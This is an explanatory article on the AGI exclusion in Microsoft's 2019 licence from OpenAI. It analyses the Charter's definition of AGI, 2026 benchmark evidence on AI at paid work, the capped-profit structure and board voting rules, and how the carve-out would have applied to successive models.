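# The AGI carve-out in the 2019 OpenAI–Microsoft partnership

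## OpenAI's charter and its definition of AGI

The AGI carve-out was a term in the partnership that Microsoft and OpenAI formed in July 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology, but its licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. The value of Microsoft's rights therefore depended on the definition of AGI, which the contract took from OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018.

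Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It published its statement of principles, the OpenAI Charter, in April 2018, shortly after Musk distanced himself from the laboratory, citing a conflict with Tesla's own AI work. Sutskever said in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) that the charter seemed necessary because, although there were settled norms for building a strong technical laboratory, there was hardly any precedent for an organisation that wanted the long-term effects of its technology to be good.

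### The Charter's commitments

The Charter states that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled even if someone else built AGI with its help. The Charter sets out four commitments based on this mission.

The charter's commitment to broadly distributed benefits bears most directly on the Microsoft deal. OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It says its primary fiduciary duty (the obligation to put someone else's interests first) is to humanity, and it promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. A company with a commercial licence to AGI would be a stakeholder with such a conflict, because it would also have to serve its own shareholders.

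In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI feared a race that left no time for precautions. A typical trigger for the pledge would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI left the other details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge of whether a rival was value-aligned. The pledge is another reason for a carve-out, because a laboratory that has sold the rights to its AGI cannot freely give its work to a competitor.

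The Charter's commitment to technical leadership, by contrast, meant that OpenAI needed outside funding. OpenAI argues there that safety advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it must work at the cutting edge, and elsewhere in the Charter it expects to need "substantial resources". It also expects AI to have broad effects on society before AGI arrives, which fits a licence for "pre-AGI" technology fairly well. The remaining commitment, to cooperate with other institutions, has little to do with ownership.

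### The definition, phrase by phrase

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is clear enough as a statement of ambition, but a board that had to apply it with a large commercial licence at stake would have to decide much that it leaves open.

The charter sets no threshold for "highly autonomous." A system that drafts a contract after a lawyer has set the task, supplied the documents and agreed to check the result works autonomously for an afternoon, but running the law practice for a year would take far more autonomy. The definition also uses the plural "systems." As worded, it would cover a single machine that does everything, but also a group of specialized systems, such as one for bookkeeping and another for driving, even if none of them were general in the ordinary sense.

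The phrase "outperform humans" leaves open which humans, and at what. Outperforming the median worker is much easier than outperforming the best one. The phrase also doesn't mention cost. Employers would often choose a system that does slightly worse work than a person at a hundredth of the price over one that does slightly better work at ten times the price. The difference between matching people and outperforming them matters when test results count ties together with wins.

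"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could be half of all tasks, occupations, hours or wages.

"Economically valuable work", read plainly, includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, so AGI would require capable robots. Someone who pictures AGI as a mind in a data centre would count only work done at a computer. The value of work also changes. If machines do bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeeping earns less and becomes a smaller share of valuable work, so somebody has to choose the year in which to measure. It is also unclear whether a system must outperform humans in tests or in actual jobs, which can happen years apart.

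Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on whether "most" counts occupations or their economic value. Imagine an economy of ten occupations whose wages total $100 billion. Six of them earn $10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2 billion, or $35 billion together, and the other four earn $25, 18, 12 and 10 billion. A system that outperforms people in only the first six covers 60% of occupations but 35% of wages, so it is AGI only if "most" counts occupations. A system that outperforms people in only the three occupations with the highest total wages covers 30% of occupations but 55% of wages, so it is AGI only if "most" counts value.

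Suppose the first system also learns the $18 billion occupation. It then passes by both number and value, with seven occupations worth $53 billion. But if the definition takes cost into account and the system costs more than human workers in that occupation, it fails by value again. The phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighing occupations by value, though OpenAI did not say so explicitly.

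### A different description in July 2019

OpenAI (2019) described AGI differently when it announced Microsoft's investment on 22 July 2019, in a post by its co-founder Greg Brockman. AGI would be a single system that could master a field of study to "the world-expert level" and master more fields than any one human, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This standard is based on expertise in fields of study, with no reference to wages. It does not include autonomy either, since OpenAI wanted AGI to work with people on problems such as climate change and health care.

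A system could meet one of these descriptions without meeting the other. AI that did the work of clerks, drivers and cooks competently could satisfy the Charter without mastering any field of study, and the announcement's description could fit a system that gave expert advice on physics, law and music but couldn't do a job. In the same post, OpenAI said it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so the public had two accounts of where the licence would end, although the contract relied on the Charter's.

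An AI model has now reached world-expert ability in at least one field before becoming reliable at ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, gives a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows in business software.

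### AI on paid work in 2026

OpenAI built its own benchmark to compare AI with humans at economically valuable work, the comparison on which the Charter's definition of AGI rests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 predominantly digital occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year. They are the ones with the largest wage bills in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each taking an expert about seven hours. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared unlabelled outputs from a model and a human professional. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. In Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan called this kind of measurement a key way to track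 progress towards AGI.

Scores on GDPval then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. If GDPval represented economically valuable work and "most" meant more than half, AI would already have met the charter's definition of AGI.

That result includes ties. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, split the 71% that GPT-5.2 had scored at a high reasoning setting into 50% wins and 21% ties. If only wins count, the model outperformed people on half of the tasks, which falls short of the "most" in OpenAI's definition. GDPval also leaves out physical work, communication between people, proprietary software and anything that depends on extensive tacit knowledge. Its tasks are fully specified, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length,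 so that the model had to work out more of the context.

The same researchers calculated how human review reduces the gains. Let *H* be the time an expert needs for a task (404 minutes on average), *R* the time to review a model's attempt (109 minutes), *M* the model's running time and *w* the share of attempts that beat the expert's work. An expert who tries the model once, and redoes the task if the attempt falls short, can expect to spend *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*. GPT-5 ran 90 times faster than the experts worked, but with its win rate of 39% the formula gives a speed-up of only 1.12. Even if a model ran instantly and always won, the speed-up would be at most 404/109, or about 3.7, as long as a person still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on the model being autonomous, as the charter's definition requires.

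AI agents score far lower on freelance projects than on GDPval. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 jobs that professionals had completed on the marketplace Upwork, including animations, floor plans, 3D models, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the jobs were worth $143,991 in total and took a human 28.9 hours on average. An AI agent succeeds at a job when human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the jobs. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with a budget of $150 per project. GPT-5.5, which scored 84.9% on GDPval, reached 6.3%.

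So the same model matches or beats professionals at most of the work in one sample and at almost none of it in the other. Both samples exclude physical labour and direct contact with clients. The Remote Labor Index also favours projects whose output an evaluator can see or hear, which tilts it towards multimedia, where current models are weak. The July scores predate GPT-6 and the later Claude models, and because the success rate rose sixfold in under a year, it has probably risen again since.

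The score also depends on who grades the work. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the grader, the agent credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the share that human graders did. An AI grader can miss flaws like the one in a submission where GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to depict was visibly malformed when the file was opened.

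Results on other tests of professional work fall between these extremes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on the multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Gemini 4 Carbon, the top model on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, has a pass rate of 45.9% on 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest GDPval ranking, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, with a rating of 1866, but this ranking cannot settle the matter because it has no human baseline and its scale is anchored to another AI model.

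In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) test AI models in eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to bring the highest returns, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They reject choosing work by its share of GDP, and they leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they launched the test in November 2026. They want to track AI progress, but their argument also allows another reading of "economically valuable", in which work is measured by what AI could add rather than by what employers pay people today.

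For each department, OpenAI's economists compared GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval with the growth in customers' use of frontier models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation across 19 departments as 0.34, so test gains account for roughly an eighth of the variation in usage growth. Businesses are using the strongest models more, with weekly requests per active user up 3.5 times between April and November, but these requests still come from people asking for help. Brand and Burnham expected this. In their view, even if models scored near-perfectly on self-contained tasks, workers would delegate and check work, and their whole jobs would not be automated.

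A board that had to rule in late 2026 on whether OpenAI had reached AGI could find respectable evidence for either answer, but the case for "not yet" is stronger. A "yes" requires a narrow reading of the definition, one that covers only well-specified digital tasks and is lenient about ties with humans. The Charter's phrases "highly autonomous" and "economically valuable work" both suggest a broader standard. Still, the narrow reading is not absurd, and OpenAI's own flagship test uses it. Microsoft and OpenAI later tried a cruder test, $100 billion in profit.

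### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI appears twelve times in the Charter but only twice in the new statement, once in a restatement of the mission and once in a reference to "other AGI efforts". The statement does not define AGI. Its five headings are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes the change as a shift from the long-term risks of AGI towards power, prosperity and present-day disputes.

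Altman repeats the Charter's worry about concentrated power more bluntly, warning of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. He omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it. Instead, he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is a much weaker commitment. He also reserves the right to change the principles and pledges to be open about when and why.

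The new text neither mentions nor withdraws the Charter. Two months later, on 24 June 2026, OpenAI still had the Charter on its website, with the 2018 definition of AGI and the promise to assist a rival unchanged.

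## The capped-profit company and the nonprofit board

The board of OpenAI's original charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, had to apply the definition of AGI. The board also controlled OpenAI LP, the company in which Microsoft invested.

### Why OpenAI created a company

OpenAI's founders had chosen a nonprofit so that research would not depend on making money. But donors get no return, and the research soon cost more than they were giving. While training a system to play the video game Dota 2, OpenAI found that a general learning algorithm kept improving as it added computing power, and found no sign of a limit. Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI (2025) put the expected cost of computing at billions of dollars a year in its counterclaims. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated in 2018 that developing AGI would take $10 billion. That was too low, since Microsoft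 alone had committed about $13 billion by early 2023.

Staff were expensive too. OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to tax disclosures cited in Kahn's *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). Many rival laboratories also belonged to companies with large cloud businesses, so they did not pay market rates for servers. In December 2018, Musk, who had left the board by then, told Altman in an email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". The email is one of the trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

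OpenAI registered the partnership in Delaware in September 2018 and announced it on 11 March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal.

### How OpenAI LP worked

A limited partnership has a general partner, who runs it, and limited partners, who hold a financial stake without general control. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and the investors and employees were limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called this hybrid a "capped-profit" company.

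An investor agreed with OpenAI on a maximum payout, or cap, before putting in money. OpenAI LP, which employed about 100 people, spent the money on research. If the company ever made a profit, the nonprofit's board could pay some of it out or reinvest all of it. Each limited partner could collect payouts up to its cap, and OpenAI Nonprofit owned everything above that.

The company's primary fiduciary duty was to advance the Charter's aims. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. For example, OpenAI was willing to merge with a rival, in line with the Charter's pledge to assist one, even if investors then received nothing.

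OpenAI warned investors of this from the start. On 31 August 2018, Altman emailed Musk an investment term sheet that opened with a warning in a large purple box. It advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all its cash. The board owed fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit, not to the limited partners, so investors could not claim that directors had breached a duty to them by putting the mission first. OpenAI kept the core of the warning for years. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a later OpenAI investment agreement, placed the mission and the Charter ahead of profit on its first page.

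Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, was unimpressed by the term sheet, calling it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure". He thought it would be hard to argue that investors were not focused on their returns. He had a point about the investors' motives, since the company was offering them a share of any profits, but the directors' duties were much less ordinary.

In the March 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was concentrating on new AI technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to create a return "only once we've created safe AGI". Under that plan, investors' profits would come from AGI itself. The Microsoft deal included a licence for pre-AGI technology, so money could arrive much earlier.

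### The arithmetic of the cap

Suppose an investor puts in an amount *I*, the payout is capped at *m* times that amount, and the stake would pay *V* without a cap. The investor receives *V* or *m* × *I*, whichever is smaller. If *V* is more than *m* × *I*, the nonprofit receives the difference, *V* − *m* × *I*.

With returns capped at 100 times the investment, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would pay $400 million, the investor keeps all of it. If it would pay $3 billion, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. To reach the cap, an investor would have to earn about 58% a year for ten years, or about 26% a year for twenty.

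The 100-times cap applied to first-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds as the risk fell. Microsoft was not part of the first round. OpenAI declined to tell Kahn Microsoft's cap, so the public did not know in 2019 how much the company's largest investor could earn.

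### Microsoft's $92 billion target

In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, the company's president, Brad Smith, projected a combined return of $92 billion on its investments in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. That was about seven times the money invested, which by then came to $13 billion. The figure came out at the trial in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reports it.

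The 2019 multiple cannot be calculated from this total, because it combines investments that could have had different caps. But the total suggests an upper bound of 80 times the investment. If the companies had left the 2019 terms alone and the other $12 billion had to return at least the money invested, the first $1 billion could account for at most $80 billion of the total.

In a footnote to the memo, Smith wrote that the $92 billion limit would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. The first increase would add $18.4 billion, more than Microsoft had invested in total. After four increases, the limit would be about $191 billion if OpenAI had paid nothing by then. There was also an adjustment for inflation, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in court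 but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) describes the order of payment, based on documents from the time of the deal. Once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. Microsoft would then take 49% until it reached the cap. Other investors and employees would also get 49%, up to about $150 billion. After that, the shares would revert to the nonprofit.

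Kahn counts the $92 billion as profit on top of the original $13 billion, while according to the trial testimony it was the whole return. Without the annual increases, OpenAI, which expected $200 million in revenue in 2023, would have needed roughly $205 billion in profit to pay Microsoft off if Kahn is right, or $180 billion if the testimony is.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that the targets of everyone with a claim under the 2023 agreement totaled $275 billion. The nonprofit's own target made up $6.08 billion of that, or about 2%. The agreement valued the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed at $60.8 million, and its target was 100 times that amount. The nonprofit would collect the excess profits only after everyone had received their targets, and Schizer pointed out that the annual increases for investors would come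 out of that excess.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, and Microsoft's combined multiple of seven was far below 100. But a limit that rises by 20% a year protects the nonprofit much less than a fixed one, because the longer OpenAI took to become profitable, the more investors could claim and the less would be left for the nonprofit. The 2025 recapitalisation removed the caps.

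### The board and its voting rule

OpenAI's announcement lists eight members of the nonprofit's board in March 2019. Three worked for OpenAI LP: Greg Brockman, the chairman and chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism; Reid Hoffman; Tasha McCauley, a virtual-reality entrepreneur; and Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk. TechCrunch's report on the day of the announcement gives the same list, except with Sue Yoon in place of Zilis.

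Two rules were meant to keep investors' interests out of the board's decisions. Only a minority of members, at most three on a board of eight, could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of limited partners and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, which OpenAI said included decisions about payouts to investors and employees.

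The rule did not mention AGI, but an AGI determination would very probably fall under it. Microsoft was a limited partner, and the determination would deny it a licence to the most valuable technology OpenAI had built, while the mission could require OpenAI to deny that licence. The rule also applied wherever interests "may conflict", so nobody would have to prove an actual conflict.

A director with shares might object that whether a system meets the Charter's definition is a question of fact, so answering it involves no choice between investors and the mission. This objection is weak because the definition leaves so much open. A director who had to decide whether matching human performance is enough, or whether physical work counts, would know which answer was better for investors. Still, the announcement does not explain who decided whether a vote fell under the rule, and a dispute about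 AGI could have started with that question.

If three directors held stakes and the other five voted by simple majority, three of those five could have decided that OpenAI had reached AGI.

Altman would probably have been able to vote. He told Musk in August 2018 he did not plan to take equity, because he liked the idea of being "completely unconflicted", though he might want some if OpenAI turned out to be building something valuable that was not AGI. In 2022 he told Musk he had never held any. Under OpenAI's announced rule, a chief executive without shares counted as disinterested, even though an AGI determination would disrupt his company's most important commercial relationship. Hoffman's position was less clear, because his charitable foundation had invested and the announcement does not cover stakes held through a foundation.

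The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI LP, so a director with loyalties to another company could still vote. When Musk was leaving the board in February 2018, Zilis asked him by text whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to stay "close and friendly" while he tried to recruit its staff for Tesla. Brockman told Kahn in July 2019 that Microsoft had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. A director chosen by Microsoft might have owned no stake personally, and the rule would have barred that director from voting only if it counted Microsoft's stake as the director's own.

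The board was therefore formally independent of investors, but Microsoft could veto certain major decisions about the company. The crisis of November 2023 also showed how much informal influence an investor and the staff could have.

### The dispute over the height of the cap

Critics objected to the cap as soon as OpenAI announced it. TechCrunch reported concern that the company was "limited" in name only and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals. On a $10 million investment, those caps would limit returns to $100 million or $200 million instead of $1 billion.

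OpenAI answered that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than the company would owe its investors and employees. If OpenAI owed them $100 billion and made $10 trillion, 99% would go to the nonprofit. It also argued that the cap of 100 times was proportionate to the risk. If an investment either reaches its cap or loses everything, an investor breaks even on average with a 1% chance of success at a cap of 100 times, or a 5% chance at 20 times.

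So the disagreement was largely about AGI. The day after the announcement, Irpan observed in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* that people who found the new structure reasonable generally took AGI seriously as a near-term possibility. Many of the others did not believe OpenAI's argument was sincere. Critics also asked what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap from 100 times to 1,000. OpenAI did not do that, but the annual increases of 2023 show that they were right to doubt that the limit was permanent.

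Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, made a similar criticism. On 14 July 2019, eight days before the companies announced their deal, she wrote to Nadella and other executives that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably comparing it with their market values. She was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". The email, which GeekWire found among the court exhibits, is strong evidence because Hood was advising colleagues on whether the cap would cost Microsoft anything and had no reason to belittle it for an audience.

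Hood added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure, its cloud business, than from any capped return. The cap limited what OpenAI LP paid its investors, not what OpenAI or other customers paid Microsoft for computing, so even a much lower cap would not have reduced that income. OpenAI's reply about the enormous value of AGI does not address this point.

Musk testified at the trial that the caps were why he had not objected to the investments of 2019 and 2021, and that such investments were compatible with a charity unless the limits were so high that profits were effectively unlimited, The Mendocino Voice reported. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on this, he answered that it depended on how high the cap was, according to Fortune (2026).

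The critics were right that ordinary success would send no excess profit to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had become only a very good software company, the first investors could have made fifty times their money without reaching the cap. The cap was designed for a company that made far more, and in that case it could have moved a great deal of money to the nonprofit, provided that the cap stayed fixed.

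### How the cap and the carve-out fit together

The cap limited how much money Microsoft could take out of OpenAI LP, and the carve-out separately limited which technology Microsoft could use.

Without the carve-out, Microsoft could have collected its full capped return and kept selling products built on AGI. Income from those products would have been Microsoft's own revenue, outside the cap, much like the Azure revenue that Hood had in mind. If the deal had included the carve-out but no cap, Microsoft would have had no licence to AGI, but as an investor it could have claimed a share of OpenAI's earnings from AGI, with no limit on the total.

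The capped-profit structure that OpenAI announced in March 2019 did not cancel an investor's stake once AGI arrived, and OpenAI expected its returns to come at that stage. Microsoft could therefore have lost access to new technology on the day of an AGI determination but still collected profits from that technology until it reached its cap.

The carve-out also took more judgement to apply than the profit cap. An accountant could add up the payments to Microsoft and compare them with the cap, but to apply the carve-out the directors had to interpret the Charter's definition of AGI, and they could expect their largest investor to dispute the result.

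## What Microsoft's $1 billion bought and what it left out

In return for investing $1 billion in July 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling pre-AGI technology. The companies also agreed to develop AI supercomputers together on Azure.

OpenAI and Microsoft did not disclose the exact terms. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, reported in 2026 that Microsoft had also obtained an option to invest a second billion. *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned online digest of filings in the case, says Microsoft's return on the first billion was capped at $20 billion, 20 times the investment. That figure is probably right, because the digest's caps for the 2019, 2021 and 2023 investments ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion) add up to the $92 billion that Nadella confirmed in court.

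Microsoft (2019) titled its press release *OpenAI forms exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft*. Kahn pointed out that week that some of the $1 billion could go straight back to Microsoft as payment for computing, since OpenAI would now rent its servers from Microsoft. OpenAI wrote that the platform the companies were building in Azure "will scale to AGI". So OpenAI expected AGI to run on Microsoft's machines, although Microsoft would have no licence to sell it.

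### Why the companies made the deal

Microsoft had not always been keen on OpenAI. In August 2017 it declined to supply computing power for OpenAI's Dota 2 project, because one of its cloud executives, Jason Zander, thought the cost made the deal "a non-starter". A few months later the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning a supplier of interchangeable chips.

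By June 2019 Scott had changed his mind, partly because of Google. He told Nadella and Bill Gates in an email that he "got very, very worried" when he looked into how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood, the finance chief, to explain why he wanted the investment. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI. Nadella later testified that he and Scott went ahead because they found OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches.

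Microsoft therefore wanted help with a problem it had in 2019, and AGI was not part of it. Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, had visited OpenAI around 2017 and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". According to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI provision when they negotiated the deal, since people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. This is a recollection from years later, but it fits Shum's opinion at the time. The two sides could agree easily because OpenAI valued the carve-out, thinking AGI was coming and would be worth more than everything else it made, while Microsoft's executives were willing to give AGI up because they did not expect to see it.

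OpenAI needed money for computing. It wrote in its announcement that the most obvious way to cover the costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would have had to hire salespeople, answer customers and fix what broke. With a licence, Microsoft would do that work and OpenAI could continue its research. Licensing also let OpenAI sell the use of some models and keep others, which it could not have done if it had sold the whole company.

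### Brockman's option

Two days after the announcement, Kahn asked whether the deal contradicted OpenAI's founding philosophy. Brockman replied that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". He said it would license some technologies to pay for its work on AGI, but would refuse to license even pre-AGI technology if that went against the mission.

If Brockman was right, OpenAI could keep a model from Microsoft either by declaring it AGI or by not licensing it. Not licensing it required no definition of AGI and no vote on whether AGI had arrived, which raises the question of why OpenAI wanted a carve-out at all.

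One answer is that OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, so it might have found it hard to refuse Microsoft a model. Microsoft could have asked for each new model and made its next investment conditional on getting it. An exclusion agreed in advance would at least spare OpenAI that argument over AGI. It would also still protect AGI if OpenAI later gave up its freedom to refuse other models, as it does seem to have done. Under the later terms that The Information describes, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 and could lose it only if OpenAI's board decided that the company had reached AGI.

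The licence for GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, fits Brockman's account of the original deal. Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to it in September 2020, more than a year after the partnership began, which suggests that Microsoft did not automatically receive every model under the 2019 contract. Altman told Musk in a text message that October, one of the exhibits collected by The Verge, that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and remained free to offer the model to everyone else online. The licence therefore gave Microsoft a working copy of the model, which OpenAI could not easily take back.

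### The evidence for the carve-out

In July 2019 the public had little more to go on than the word "pre-AGI" in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI did not say that AGI was excluded, who would decide when it had arrived, or what would then happen to existing licences. Kahn correctly wrote that Microsoft would sell technology short of AGI, but a reader could also have taken the announcement to mean that the companies would negotiate about AGI later.

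OpenAI later described the carve-out on the "Our structure" page of its website. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the passage. "The board determines when we've attained AGI," OpenAI wrote, and it defined AGI almost exactly as in the Charter. Intellectual property (IP) licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft excluded any system that met the definition.

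This was much more specific than the announcement. It gave the decision to the nonprofit's board and extended the exclusion beyond the licence to "other commercial terms", which could mean almost anything the companies had agreed about money or computing. But it was still OpenAI's summary of a contract that outsiders could not read, and the page was meant to show that the nonprofit was in charge, so OpenAI had a motive to make the board's power sound simple. Microsoft, though, would have had good reason to object to a false description of its rights. OpenAI rewrote the page after its recapitalisation in October 2025, and the current *Our structure* does not mention an AGI determination.

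The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. Field's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI, which is almost word for word the Charter's. The companies would have had little reason to define AGI in a contract unless something depended on it, so the definition is good evidence that AGI had legal consequences from the beginning and that OpenAI did not invent the carve-out afterwards to reassure the public.

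The contract's definition differs in substance from the Charter's only in referring to "a highly autonomous system", in the singular. This wording puts Microsoft in a somewhat better position. If OpenAI had presented a group of specialised models as AGI, Microsoft could have answered that no single system met the definition, though OpenAI could have replied that a collection of models working together is a system.

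Field's account leaves out the clauses that would matter most in a dispute. It is unclear how the contract worded the scope of the licence, whether it named the board as the judge of AGI, what standard the judge had to apply and whether Microsoft could challenge the result. If the board could decide at its sole discretion, Microsoft would have had to show something like bad faith to overturn a determination. If the decision had to be reasonable, Microsoft could have brought experts to argue that it was not. And if the contract defined AGI but named no judge, a court might have had to decide whether a machine outperformed humans at most economically valuable work.

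The trial did little to clear this up. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, according to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*.

### What would happen to models A, B and C

Suppose OpenAI builds three models, A, B and C, in successive years. It licenses A and B to Microsoft, which builds A into its office software and is about to add B to its search engine. OpenAI then finishes C, which can run a law practice or a warehouse for months without help, and the nonprofit's board has to decide whether C is AGI.

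While the directors deliberate, OpenAI can keep C to itself by using the option Brockman described. If the board then votes that C is AGI, C falls outside Microsoft's licence and Microsoft cannot use it in its products. As an investor, Microsoft can still receive profits OpenAI makes from C, up to its cap.

As OpenAI described it, the carve-out took away Microsoft's existing claim to AGI but did not forbid OpenAI to sell AGI to Microsoft under a new contract. The board would have to judge whether such a sale served OpenAI's mission, and OpenAI could ask a much higher price than it had in 2019.

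Commentators disagree about whether Microsoft would have kept its rights to existing models after a declaration of AGI. GeekWire writes that the declaration would have cut Microsoft off from future models, which implies that it would have kept the old ones. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms would have ended. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, likewise describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming "null and void". If they are right, a vote by OpenAI's board that AGI had been achieved would have forced Microsoft to remove OpenAI's models from its office software.

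GeekWire's version fits OpenAI's wording better. OpenAI wrote that "such a system" was excluded, meaning the AGI, and A and B are not AGI. Microsoft would also have been reckless to build products on models it could lose overnight, though executives who thought AGI was a fantasy might have accepted that risk without worrying about it.

Even if Microsoft keeps A and B, the public descriptions leave unclear what happens to technology between B and C. Microsoft might train its licensed copy of B further until it can do everything that C does, which would make it AGI. OpenAI might also use C to write training material for an improved version of B. That version would fall well short of AGI, but much of its ability would come from a model that Microsoft has no right to use.

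"Pre-AGI" can refer to a date or to a level of ability. Suppose OpenAI releases a small translation model a year after reaching AGI. Microsoft could claim the model because it is nowhere near AGI. OpenAI could answer that the licence covered only technology built before it reached AGI.

Research methods may matter more than any of these models. Suppose C is B trained in a new way. If Microsoft's licence includes the method, its engineers could apply it to B, on the supercomputers they built with OpenAI, and produce an equivalent of C. The carve-out would then delay Microsoft only by the time the training took. OpenAI's announcement and its later description do not distinguish methods from models. In October 2025, the companies agreed on separate rules for what they called "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems".

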